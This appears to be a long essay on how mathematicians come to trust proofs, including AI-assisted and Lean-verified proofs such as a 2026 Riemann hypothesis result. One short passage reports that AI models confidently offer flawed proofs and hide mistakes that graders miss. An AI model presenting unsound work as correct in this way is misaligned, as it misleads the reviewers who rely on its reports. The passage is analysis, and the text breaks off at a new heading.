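| The quality of a respected journal often increases my confidence in a proof | 67% | 17% |
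| I am often very confident in a proof in a respected journal because I trust its author | 83% | 7% |

The table shortens the statements. The original phrase "not uncommon" doesn't specify how often this happens. A mathematician who takes one published proof in ten on trust could agree with all three statements. The survey therefore shows that the habit is widespread, but not what share of mathematical belief depends on it.

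Of the same 118 people, 74% said that they sometimes read a published proof to improve their understanding without checking whether it was correct. In earlier interviews with nine successful mathematicians at a leading American department, one said of correctness, "If it's in a journal, then I assume it is". But another said that if she could not follow a proof, she would be "psychologically disabled" from using its result, even if somebody she respected immensely believed it.

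Weber and colleagues use these findings to argue against a common view in mathematics education, that only deduction convinces mathematicians and that students should learn to be convinced the same way. They think that authority and examples also convince mathematicians, with good reason. The usual objection is that mathematicians keep looking for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture despite the numerical evidence, so the evidence can't have convinced them. Weber and colleagues reply that mathematicians may want a proof of something they no longer doubt. They borrow the philosopher Alexander Paseau's comparison with marathon runners, who don't drive to the finish because they also want to run.

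The reverse also happens, at least among students. When Efraim Fischbein showed high-school students a proof that n³ − n is always divisible by 6, many accepted the proof as valid but still wanted to test the claim on a large number. Accepting the proof had not made them fully confident in the claim.

If most mathematicians accept at least some published proofs without checking them, readability can't directly explain their trust in those proofs. It could still matter indirectly, by affecting the judgement of the referees and specialists they rely on. An experiment on how legibility affects trust should therefore include both people who can check the proof and people who would have to defer to them.

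### What mathematicians mean when they call a proof simple

*Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014), the largest study of how mathematicians appraise proofs, surveyed 255 mathematicians recruited through American departments, more than half of them PhD students. Each participant thought of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rated how accurately 80 adjectives described it on a five-point scale. The study did not test whether participants accepted the proofs. Inglis and Aberdein analysed the ratings using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together.

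The words fell into the four clusters of aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility, plus a fifth group of words such as "crude" and "careless", which hardly anyone thought described the chosen proof. "Beautiful" belonged to the aesthetic group, with words such as "striking" and "ingenious". "Simple" was the opposite of "dense" and "difficult", so it indicated low intricacy.

The correlation between "beautiful" and "simple" was only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between "elegant" and "simple" was 0.15, although Michael Atiyah had claimed that "elegance is more or less synonymous with simplicity". "Enlightening" was much more strongly correlated with "beautiful", at 0.57. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that when mathematicians try to think of beautiful proofs, they think of simple ones first because those are easier to remember. This could make beauty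 and simplicity seem connected even if most beautiful proofs are not simple.

An older survey slightly supports the traditional view. David Wells asked 68 mathematicians to rate the beauty of 24 theorems, which he stated without proofs. Some marked down a theorem about writing primes as sums of two squares because it lacked a simple proof. They were judging theorems and explaining their own reasons, so this is weaker evidence about how they would have judged the proof itself.

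Beauty is also some distance from trust. It would be more useful to know whether mathematicians who call a proof simple also call it rigorous or accurate, and the published results allow a rough estimate. For each adjective, Inglis and Aberdein list five numbers, called loadings, that measure how strongly it goes with each of the five groups. Multiplying the loadings of two adjectives group by group and adding up the products gives their approximate correlation. For "beautiful" and "simple" the method gives 0.07, close to the 0.08 that the researchers measured directly. The estimates for three other adjectives are as follows:

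| | "Rigorous" | "Accurate" |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| "Explanatory" | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| "Simple" | −0.08 | −0.01 |

Mathematicians who called a proof clear were somewhat more likely to call it rigorous and accurate, while calling it simple was almost unrelated to either judgement. This fits the idea that legibility matters more than simplicity for confidence in a proof, but the estimates don't establish causation. Clear writing might make a proof seem more accurate, careful authors might write more clearly, or readers who like a proof might praise it in every way. Participants also chose which proofs to judge, so the sample probably contained few they thought were wrong.

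Mathematicians also disagree about when to call a proof "simple". In a follow-up study, *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) had a group of mathematicians rate the same proof, and the ratings differed widely on all four dimensions, including intricacy. Anyone who claims that people trust simpler proofs more therefore has to specify who finds them simple. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by measuring length, which does not depend on the reader. "Short" is also among the most common adjectives for proofs on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians discuss research questions.

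In an experiment reported in *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein found that mathematicians' aesthetic judgements of proofs tended to move towards those of others. Praise for a proof's elegance therefore partly reflects earlier praise, and may count for less when several mathematicians agree than it would if they had formed their opinions independently.

A proof's appeal may also depend more on whether people think they understand it than on whether they do. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, asked undergraduates to rate the aesthetics of a proof and measured their understanding in three ways. Students who said they understood the proof better tended to rate it more highly. The other two measures, which were based on the students' performance, had almost no relationship with the ratings. Research mathematicians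 might be better judges of their own understanding, but the result is a reason not to treat their enthusiasm for a proof as a test of whether they understand it.

The most direct evidence that a proof's presentation can persuade readers without their checking it properly comes from people with less training. Weber (2008) cites a study by Gary Martin and Guershon Harel in which trainee primary-school teachers often judged a proof more by its form than by its content. In another study he cites, 13 undergraduate mathematics students judged a flawed proof in real analysis. Only six rejected it, and only two of those had a legitimate mathematical reason. Both studies measured whether participants believed a proof was correct, but experts may be much harder to fool.

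### Early-career mathematicians and AI

By 2026 the opinions of people entering mathematics were changing quickly. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. The survey ran from 17 September, nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, to 8 October. Almost all the answers came in before OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts on 6 October, which the survey's organisers think may have changed many people's views.

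The organisers warn against treating the survey as rigorous data collection. They distributed it through colleagues, department mailing lists and group chats, and they say that their own views may have influenced the questions and which groups they contacted. In the survey, 69.9% of respondents said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics. That figure measures career plans, and no multiple-choice question was about whether respondents believed AI-generated proofs. One respondent complained that the survey included no question about the competence of AI at all.

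The written comments are more informative about proofs, though they are individual opinions. One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, on which every plank is solid but the walker never touches the valley below. The respondent wrote, "I know the proof is correct, but I don't know why it is correct".

Another respondent described a fully AI-generated paper closely related to a current project. The writing was so dense that the respondent could not understand the statement of the main theorem, and none of the paper's human authors could explain it clearly. The project had stalled for several weeks. The poor legibility gave no particular reason to think the result was false, but it prevented the respondent from building on it. A survey that asked only whether respondents trusted a proof would miss this effect.

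In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) observed seven people as they each formalised six informal proofs in Lean, three without AI and three with any AI tools they liked. Experienced Lean users on the research team graded both the formal statement and the proof. Access to AI raised the chance of a correct answer by about 30 percentage points (uncertainty range 10 to 50) and had no clear effect on the time taken.

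Most participants did much of the formalising themselves and rejected AI suggestions that seemed wrong. The one participant who left most of the work to AI had little experience of Lean or mathematics and solved only one problem. In a separate survey of 31 people with experience of formalisation, of those who used AI at least sometimes, 73% complained that it was unreliable. They kept using it, which makes sense when Lean can check the proof and a person can reject a bad suggestion.

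Collins and colleagues measured accuracy and preferences, so their results show how people use an unreliable assistant, not whether they would accept its finished proof as established. The study had very few participants, and telling them to use tools in one of the two weeks may have led some to use AI more than they normally would. The data come from 2025, before systems that could carry out long formalisation tasks on their own became popular.

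### Are simpler machine proofs trusted more?

None of these studies tested whether mathematicians' acceptance of a proof changes when its length, legibility or machine origin varies but the mathematics stays the same. The claim that they trust simpler machine proofs more therefore rests on historical cases. The surveys and experiments make parts of this claim plausible, because they show that readers use cues other than the argument itself and that clarity is associated with perceived accuracy. They do not support the claim for simplicity in general, because mathematicians' ratings of simplicity were almost unrelated to their ratings of rigour.

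The historical cases are hard to compare. The short Robbins proof won acceptance quickly, while the long proof of the four-colour theorem caused controversy, but the Robbins proof came twenty years later, when mathematicians were more familiar with computers. OpenAI's two results of 2026 are easier to compare because they appeared within four months of each other. The short unit distance proof convinced specialists quickly, but they were still reviewing the much longer Navier–Stokes paper weeks after its release. Yet the Clay Mathematics Institute called the Navier–Stokes problem apparently settled after only three days, by which time OpenAI had also announced a Lean verification. The difference in length and legibility seems to have affected evaluation and understanding of the paper more than belief in the theorem. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the results belong to different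 fields and one concerned a million-dollar prize.

A suitable experiment would use a dozen theorems that the participants have the background to follow but have not seen proved. For each theorem, researchers would prepare a correct proof and a copy with one serious error. They would write both in a compressed form and in a longer form that spells out routine steps, with a clear and a muddled version of each form. This would separate the effect of length from that of legibility, and would test a suggestion from Viteri and DeDeo's model that extra connections between claims can make a longer proof easier to believe.

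Half the readers would learn that an AI system had worked on the proof, and half that a mathematician had. Both descriptions could be true if an AI system drafted each proof and a mathematician revised it. With two options each for correctness, length, prose and description, there would be 16 versions of the proof of every theorem, and each reader would see only one of them.

The experiment would then measure the four attitudes separately. Participants would estimate the probability that the theorem is true and the probability that this proof is correct, say whether they would use the result in their own papers, and try to adapt the argument to a related problem. The last task would measure understanding without relying on participants' own assessments of it.

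The flawed copies are needed to find out whether a preference tracks correctness. Suppose readers accept 75% of the correct proofs and 25% of the flawed ones when the prose is muddled. If clear prose raises these figures to 90% and 40%, the gap stays at 50 percentage points, and clarity has mostly made readers more willing to accept any proof. If the figures become 90% and 10%, clarity has helped readers find errors. With only correct proofs, researchers would see the same rise from 75% to 90% in both cases and could not tell which had happened.

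Such an experiment is feasible. Researchers would need about 250 judgements on each side of the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 75% to 85% at the usual 5% significance level. The 94 mathematicians in Weber and Czocher's study gave about 470 judgements, nearly enough for one such comparison. However, judgements from the same person are not fully independent, and testing whether the effect of clarity depends on how the author is described would require many more judgements. The larger surveys had over 250 participants, so a large enough sample is possible, though judging an unfamiliar proof takes much longer than filling in a questionnaire.

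The proofs would have to be short enough to judge in one sitting, so the results might not apply to a proof with millions of lines. For a proof that long, researchers could vary the material that readers see. Some readers might get a formal statement built from familiar definitions, and others an equivalent statement built from new ones. Researchers could also include or leave out a report from a second checker or a summary of the main ideas. Some of the formal statements would need a deliberate mistake, to test whether readers notice it.

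## Correct but not understood

One respondent to the 2026 survey of early-career mathematicians was sure that an AI proof was correct but did not know why. A mathematician who understands a proof can explain why the theorem holds, adapt the method to a related problem, and tell which step would fail if an assumption changed. A proof checker's verdict gives a person none of these abilities, even when it leaves no real doubt that the theorem is true.

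Thurston thought these abilities were the point of the subject. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* he argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, and that counting new theorems doesn't measure this. His main example was the derivative, which measures how fast a quantity changes. People may think of it as the slope of a curve, a speed, a rule that turns x² into 2x, or what a curve looks like under a very strong microscope. The formal definition, which uses limits, is the only one a proof assistant needs. All of these give 6 for x² at x = 3, but someone who pictures a slope sees at once that a smooth hill is level at its top, while someone who knows only the formal definition has to work it out.

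### One sum, two proofs

In *Mathematical Explanation* (1978), the philosopher Mark Steiner proposed an account of what makes a proof explanatory. On his account, the proof must rely on a characterising property, which distinguishes something in the theorem from other members of the same family. Readers must be able to see that the result depends on this property. If they put a different member of the family into the proof, they should see how the theorem fails or changes.

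The formula 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 has a proof of each kind. The first uses induction:

> The formula is right for n = 1, since 1 × 2/2 = 1. Suppose it is right for some n. Adding n + 1 to both sides gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is the formula for the next number. So it is right for every n.

The second writes the list twice, once in each direction:

> Write 1, 2, …, n in a row, and n, …, 2, 1 underneath. Every column adds up to n + 1, and there are n columns. So twice the sum is n(n + 1).

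Both proofs are valid and about equally short. The induction starts from the formula and confirms it, without showing where it came from. The second proof shows why the answer is half of a product. It depends on the numbers being evenly spaced, so that each step to the right raises the top number by as much as it lowers the bottom one.

A reader who has seen this argument can try it on other lists. Writing 3, 7, 11, 15 above its reverse gives four columns that each add up to 18, so the sum is half of 72, or 36. For 1, 2, 4, 8, the columns add up to 9, 6, 6 and 9, and the method fails because the numbers are unevenly spaced. Someone who knows only the induction proof has to guess a new formula before starting another proof.

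Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that some proofs seem explanatory without fitting Steiner's definition, and that what counts as an explanation depends on the reader's question. They are probably right that no single property makes a proof explanatory for everyone. Steiner's idea of varying the object still works well as a test of whether someone understands a proof, because we can see whether they can do it.

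### A proof released as code

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … Riemann extended this function to complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that these other points all have real part 1/2.

These points control how far the count of primes is from the usual estimate. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the estimate is too high by about 3,100. If the hypothesis is true, the error at ten billion cannot exceed about 92,000, and it can never grow much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted.

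Lean's library has its own version of the statement:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, the Riemann hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes s = 1 because the function is infinite there and Lean supplies a default value. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit a proof.

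On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof in a four-page note. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he had worked on it in earnest since 6 October, found the decisive combination of methods on 15 November and reached a more general theorem the next day. He had chosen the direction, but Mint (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper. He said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

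In a passage reprinted in the newsletter thezvi, Alpöge calls the proof's argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who in the late 1960s found a new way to prove cases of a related theorem about equations in finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting repetitions, so if the degree is 1,000 and every solution counts 50 times, there are at most 20 solutions.

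Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers, which Alpöge describes as the obstacle. In the new proof, high divisibility seems to serve a similar purpose. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that a central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. A whole number that is divisible by 2⁵⁰ and smaller than 2⁵⁰ has to be 0, and roughly this kind of conflict between divisibility and size leads to the exponent 1/2.

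A reader can follow this sketch without being able to adapt the method or find the step that would fail. The original release gave readers no practical way to understand the method better.

### How people checked it

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The communities applied four criteria that a mathematics blog had published on 12 November, eight days before the release: the statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. For the third criterion, they wrote a separate file that contained the hypothesis and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in that file.

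In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) published a log of the checks he ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The table combines his log with the times from Head Topics.

| Check | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | Whether the release is complete |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms | Whether the proof assumes something unproved |
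| Replay every file through the official kernel | No rejections | Whether a tactic bypassed the kernel |
| Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in about 28 minutes | Faults in the official kernel |
| Run con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in about 3 minutes | Faults in the official kernel |
| Run lean4lean on every file | Accepted, though five files first needed a higher limit on computation | Faults in the official kernel |

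*Гипотеза Римана* reports that on 22 November Sutherland was still replaying the whole exported proof through the official kernel. The joint statement had already named the official kernel among the programs that checked the export, so presumably someone else had finished a run before him.

A more serious worry is the version of Lean. Sutherland compiled the files with version 4.33.1, which still had the bug that Trail of Bits found and came before the three kernel fixes in version 4.34.0. This would have been a good reason to wait if the official system had been the only checker. The other checkers remove most of the worry, because a fault would have had to get past them as well as the official system. According to the joint statement, two of them, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem as long as set theory is sound.

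Some people may also be uneasy that one Anthropic product helped run checks on a proof that another had helped write. But the results came from ordinary programs that anyone could run, and dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export file.

Head Topics reports that Sutherland also tested the statement by using the theorem to derive other claims known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If the formal statement had a hidden mistake, those claims would probably not follow from it.

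### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The size of the release was a poor guide to the size of the argument. Alpöge had said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but on 23 November he said the page count was a joke and apologised for the confusion. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," he wrote in a post quoted by Business Standard. He thought much of the material might prove unnecessary.

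Two days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two shorter versions that prove the same five theorems. One has about 76,000 lines, 99.6% fewer than the original. The other is meant to be easier to read and has about 300,000 lines. It is four times as long as the first, as we would expect if legibility and shortness are different properties. At ten seconds a line, a person working full time would need about five weeks to read the shorter one, about 21 weeks to read the one meant to be easier to read, and 23 years to read the original.

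According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version on 26 November, and the checking software found no errors. Shortening a formal proof is much safer than shortening an informal one, because the checker rejects the result if an editor deletes a necessary step.

Rubinstein is also writing an account of the mathematics, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. He breaks the basic argument into 15 steps. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages, and several intermediate results still lack a proof that people can easily follow. Root.cz describes two longer accounts, one of 1,687 pages by the rh-lean-roadmap project and one of 1,155 pages by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. AI systems did much of the work on both, and nobody has yet reviewed either in full.

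These lengths are close to what one specialist expected. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London guessed that mathematicians working together could get the proof below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000, though he said it would not be easy, according to Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. An unreviewed text of 1,155 pages shows that somebody can write the argument out at that length, but it gives much less evidence about whether a reader will understand it.

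The company Axiom Math has already tried to adapt the method, and on 29 November it announced that it had extended the result to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and that it assumes three outside theorems as axioms. Someone still has to compare those axioms with the published theorems they stand for. If the extension holds up, it will be evidence that someone can use the method in a new setting, but weaker evidence that a person understands it, because an AI system may have done the adapting.

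### What the theorem is good for in the meantime

People can use a theorem without understanding its proof, as with the Miller–Rabin test for primes. Passing the test with random bases never quite proves that a number is prime. Alpöge's result covers the zeta function and a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Eric Bach proved in 1990 that if the Riemann hypothesis holds for that whole family, every odd composite number n fails the test for some base below 2(ln n)². An odd number that passes for every base up to that limit is then certainly prime.

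For a number of 300 digits, the limit is at most about 954,000 bases. Testing them all takes much more work than ten random rounds, and other fast methods of proving primality exist, so few people will want to do it. But it removes the objection that readers cannot tell how the author chose the bases, and it requires no knowledge of Stepanov.

The mathematician Ken Ono has said that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, according to Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. If a paper needs only the cases that Alpöge proved, its conclusions no longer depend on an open question.

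The theorem about which numbers can be written as x² + y² + 10z², with its 18 exceptions, also assumes the hypothesis for functions attached to elliptic curves. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the new result does not extend beyond the Dirichlet family to the wider versions of the conjecture, so the theorem remains conditional. To remove the condition, somebody has to find out whether the method works for those functions too, and a kernel's confirmation that the existing proof is correct does not help with that.

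### Whether a checked proof is enough

For about a year and a half before Alpöge's announcement, an interviewer had been asking mathematicians how they would feel if AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepted but no person could understand. Head Topics summarises their answers. The proof was hypothetical, so their expectations can be compared with what happened.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gave the most confident answer. He would confirm the formal statement and compare the results of several different kernels. If the results left little doubt, he would call the proof a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first. He expected researchers to study it one part at a time.

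The events of November followed this plan closely. But de Moura cannot guarantee that anyone will want to do the studying. In the 1970s, Thurston rapidly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years most people had left the field. Thurston thought that his papers had given them theorems without the way of thinking behind them, and he heard that colleagues were steering students away from the subject because he seemed to be completing it. The Riemann hypothesis is famous enough to attract plenty of volunteers, but some of the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October may not attract any.

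Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison took nearly the opposite view. He would not personally regard a Lean file as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis if it were 20 billion tokens long (fragments of text that language models process) and nobody could read it. The real file is 1.3 gigabytes, perhaps a fiftieth of that size, and the shorter versions are far smaller.

By Ellenberg's standard, most mathematicians also lack a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, since they would never manage to read one. He could reply that other people have read it, but then the standard applies to the community and no longer to him. His standard also implies that the Riemann hypothesis becomes gradually more proved as Rubinstein's draft improves, although the reasons for thinking it true hardly change. Ellenberg's answer makes more sense as a description of what he wants from a proof than as a claim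 about what establishes a theorem. A readable text is certainly not enough to establish one. Alessandro Maria Masullo's human-written, 940-page manuscript also aims to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but according to thezvi, Masullo says it is far from ready.

Daniel Litt gave two reasons why people might not understand a proof. The author may have explained it badly, or it may be so complicated that nobody could read it in a lifetime. In the first case, he expected many mathematicians to work through the proof with AI's help. In the second, he expected that they would become more confident of something they already believed, and that their working lives would change very little.

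So far the Riemann proof looks like a case of bad explanation, since more than 99% of it was unnecessary. But nobody outside the project could have known that on 20 November. Litt's distinction is hard to apply because a better idea might still shorten a proof that has resisted shortening. For example, a program that uses only resolution needs an enormous proof of the pigeonhole principle, but a person can prove it in one sentence by counting. We can recognise a badly explained proof once somebody has explained it well, but we may never be sure that a proof has no good explanation.

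Some philosophers go further and deny that a proof is valuable mainly because it is correct. In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called Pythiagora that could instantly determine whether any mathematical statement was true. He thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because people would stop looking for proofs, which are where the methods and concepts come from. Kevin Buzzard's reaction to an earlier project, Claude's 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, fits this view. He compiled the code himself and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. People already had the theorem and an argument for it.

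Kempe's work on the four-colour theorem supports Rav surprisingly well. Kempe's proof was wrong, but Heawood used its chains of colours to prove that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken built on the same idea 86 years later. Heawood first had to find the step that failed, though. People can safely take ideas from a faulty proof only when they know which parts of it hold, so correctness still matters even if most of a proof's value lies in its ideas. Unlike Pythiagora, the imaginary machine that only answers yes or no, Alpöge's file contains a complete argument, and others started extracting ideas from it within a week.

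Terence Tao was more cautious than de Moura about what happens afterwards. He pointed out that solving a problem does not always bring a clear conceptual explanation, and that the four-colour theorem still has none. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hoped that AI systems would become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs. If they do, the gap between proof and understanding could close quickly, and Rubinstein's draft gives this some support. But a kernel checks only the Lean code, so an AI system's explanation of correct code can still be wrong.

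### Who decides that the problem is solved

One could also hold that a result becomes part of mathematics only when mathematicians accept it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules come close to this. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. On 22 November, a day after the joint statement, the institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved.

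In December, the institute had not yet decided whether Alpöge could receive the million dollars. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He called the announcement historically significant and expected the proof to take time to understand.

A two-year wait makes sense for a proof that people check by reading, because readers find some errors only when they try to use the result. It adds less once several kernels have accepted a formal proof, although it gives people time to find bugs in those kernels. The main benefit would then be that more mathematicians have time to understand the argument.

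Kempe's proof shows that acceptance is a poor test of truth. It is also unclear whose acceptance should count, since the Lean and Mathlib communities were satisfied within a day, while the institute follows a slower procedure. Acceptance is a better guide to what people will teach and build on, and for those purposes the prize rules may be reasonable. James Maynard, who won a Fields Medal for work on prime numbers, was "super excited" to see a solution, but AI's role in producing it struck him as "slightly unsatisfying". Both reactions are reasonable, because he now knows that the hypothesis is true but not yet why.

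### When formalising a proof helped its author

Formalising a proof can do more than confirm it. The best evidence comes from Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, and a theorem he proved with Dustin Clausen in a theory that combines algebra with ideas about distance and limits. Scholze thought it might be his most important result so far, but the proof was so intricate that he doubted whether anyone else had checked the details. In December 2020 he challenged people to formalise it, and called the project the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Slides from Lean (2026) quote him admitting to "some small lingering doubts". According to Computational Complexity (2026), Scholze wanted to convince himself, whereas Hales wanted to convince the world about the Kepler conjecture.

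A team led by Johan Commelin verified the hardest part in about six months and the whole theorem by July 2022, with only minor corrections. According to the slides, they also simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using Lean as a guide. Scholze had found it almost impossible to keep all the objects in his head at once. Lean kept track of them, so each person could work on one piece and rely on the exact statements of the other pieces.

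Scholze also came to understand his own argument better. He later wrote that he had not at first understood why it worked, or why the proof had to leave the real numbers for a more complicated system built from whole numbers. To formalise one step, the team had to develop a good deal of convex geometry. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The theory uses non-convex regions, such as the set of points where √|x| + √|y| is at most 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in this region, but their midpoint is not, because √½ + √½ is about 1.41. Seeing the team's work, Scholze realised that the key to his proof was to replace a non-convex problem about real numbers with a convex problem about whole numbers.

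Scholze could now say which feature of the problem the proof depended on, which is the kind of understanding Steiner's test checks for. He then asked other mathematicians whether anyone had used the same reduction before. He had written a correct proof without knowing which feature it depended on, so even an author can be in the position of someone who has been told only that a proof is correct.

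The experiment supports de Moura's hope that understanding can follow formal checking, but the team gained that understanding by translating the proof themselves and asking Scholze about the steps that gave them trouble. With the Riemann hypothesis, an AI system did most of that work before anyone else saw the argument. The mathematicians now writing it out for human readers could learn from it in the same way, though they would probably learn less if they left the hard passages to Claude.

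## When a readable proof misleads

Clear writing makes a mistake in a proof easier to find, but it also makes readers more willing to believe the proof, whether or not it contains a mistake. A reader convinced by a well-written proof can't easily tell whether the clarity helped them check it or just made them more willing to believe it.

Readers also used to be able to judge an author by the prose, because someone who explained a hard argument well and dwelt on the steps that mattered had probably understood it. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao says that a terrible mathematician would also have been a terrible mathematical writer, but that "AI has broken that signal."

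Suppose half the proofs submitted to a journal are correct, and that 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the flawed ones have good prose. A proof with good prose then has an 80% chance of being correct. If authors start polishing everything with language models, so that 95% of both kinds have good prose, that chance falls to 50%, and good prose is no longer evidence of correctness. Readers who check the steps still benefit from the clarity, but those who relied on the writing to judge the mathematics can no longer do so.

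Nobody seems to have measured how reliably good writing used to indicate a correct proof, and Kempe's readable but mistaken proof shows that it could mislead. But Tao's argument depends only on the weaker claim that good mathematical prose used to be hard to produce without understanding, which is very plausible.

### How AI-written proofs go wrong

In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt describes two common faults in AI-written proofs. A model may cite a real theorem but overstate what it proves, or it may make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Both faults occur in passages that human readers already tend to skim.

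Litt was discussing First Proof, a 2026 test with ten research problems whose solutions the organisers withheld until the end. He thought the AI systems had together solved perhaps eight of the problems, while also producing thousands of pages of garbage. In the organisers' own trials, according to The Sociable, GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink confidently offered proofs of all ten, but only two survived expert review. Newer models do better, but in those trials the models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their proofs were correct.

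Litt says that students make errors unintentionally, whereas the models "are not very honest". This may attribute an intention to language models that they don't have. Training that rewards answers a grader accepts will also reward hidden mistakes the grader misses, so a model can produce them without intending to deceive.

### Proving Euclid again

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three language models write new proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model saw the statement and a list of the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could cite, but no human proof. The researchers then compared the model's citations with those in Heath's English translation.

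The similarity of two proofs here is the number of items that both cite divided by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B, C and D and another cites C, D and E, their similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. Two runs of Opus had an average similarity of about 0.68, while Opus and Heath had 0.37. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Heath's.

Proposition 18 of Book V is an extreme case. Euclid proves by contradiction, from three earlier propositions, that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. The AI verified the claim directly from the definition of proportion, so the two proofs had no citations in common.

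Part of the gap arises because the researchers told the models to list everything they used, whereas Euclid often leaves a definition unmentioned. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed Heath's path and differed only in how finely they cited, and about 27% took a different route. The figure of 0.68 also compares a model with itself. Different models resembled one another more than they resembled Heath, but the study had only one human text, and two human authors might differ just as much. Still, the style was hard to change, as GPT-6 Astra's citations hardly changed when the researchers instructed it to prefer established results.

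Earlier studies cited by Li and colleagues found that AI proofs were verbose, repeated local details, and tended to rely on procedures and algebra rather than geometric insight. The models' Euclid proofs were also longer than Heath's, averaging 568 words for Opus, 702 for Fable and 375 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 314 for Heath. Li and colleagues suggest that building from the foundations may explain some of the verbosity. GPT-6 Astra doesn't fit that explanation well, because it cited definitions and axioms even more often than Opus did, yet its proofs were only about a fifth longer than Heath's. The study didn't test whether people found any of the proofs hard to read.

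Experts confirmed between seven and ten faulty proofs in each Opus run, or about 2%. The flaws included missing cases, unsupported claims and points in impossible positions. They occurred mostly where the human proof was long, and no proposition had a faulty proof in all three runs. An AI judge found no errors from the two newer models. But that judge did most of the checking, and the experts reviewed only the proofs it rejected and a sample of those that took a different route, so a plausible error in a familiar-looking proof could have gone unnoticed. Euclid's own proofs were almost certainly in the models' training data, so these error rates are weak evidence of how the models would do in research.

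### Ten results in August

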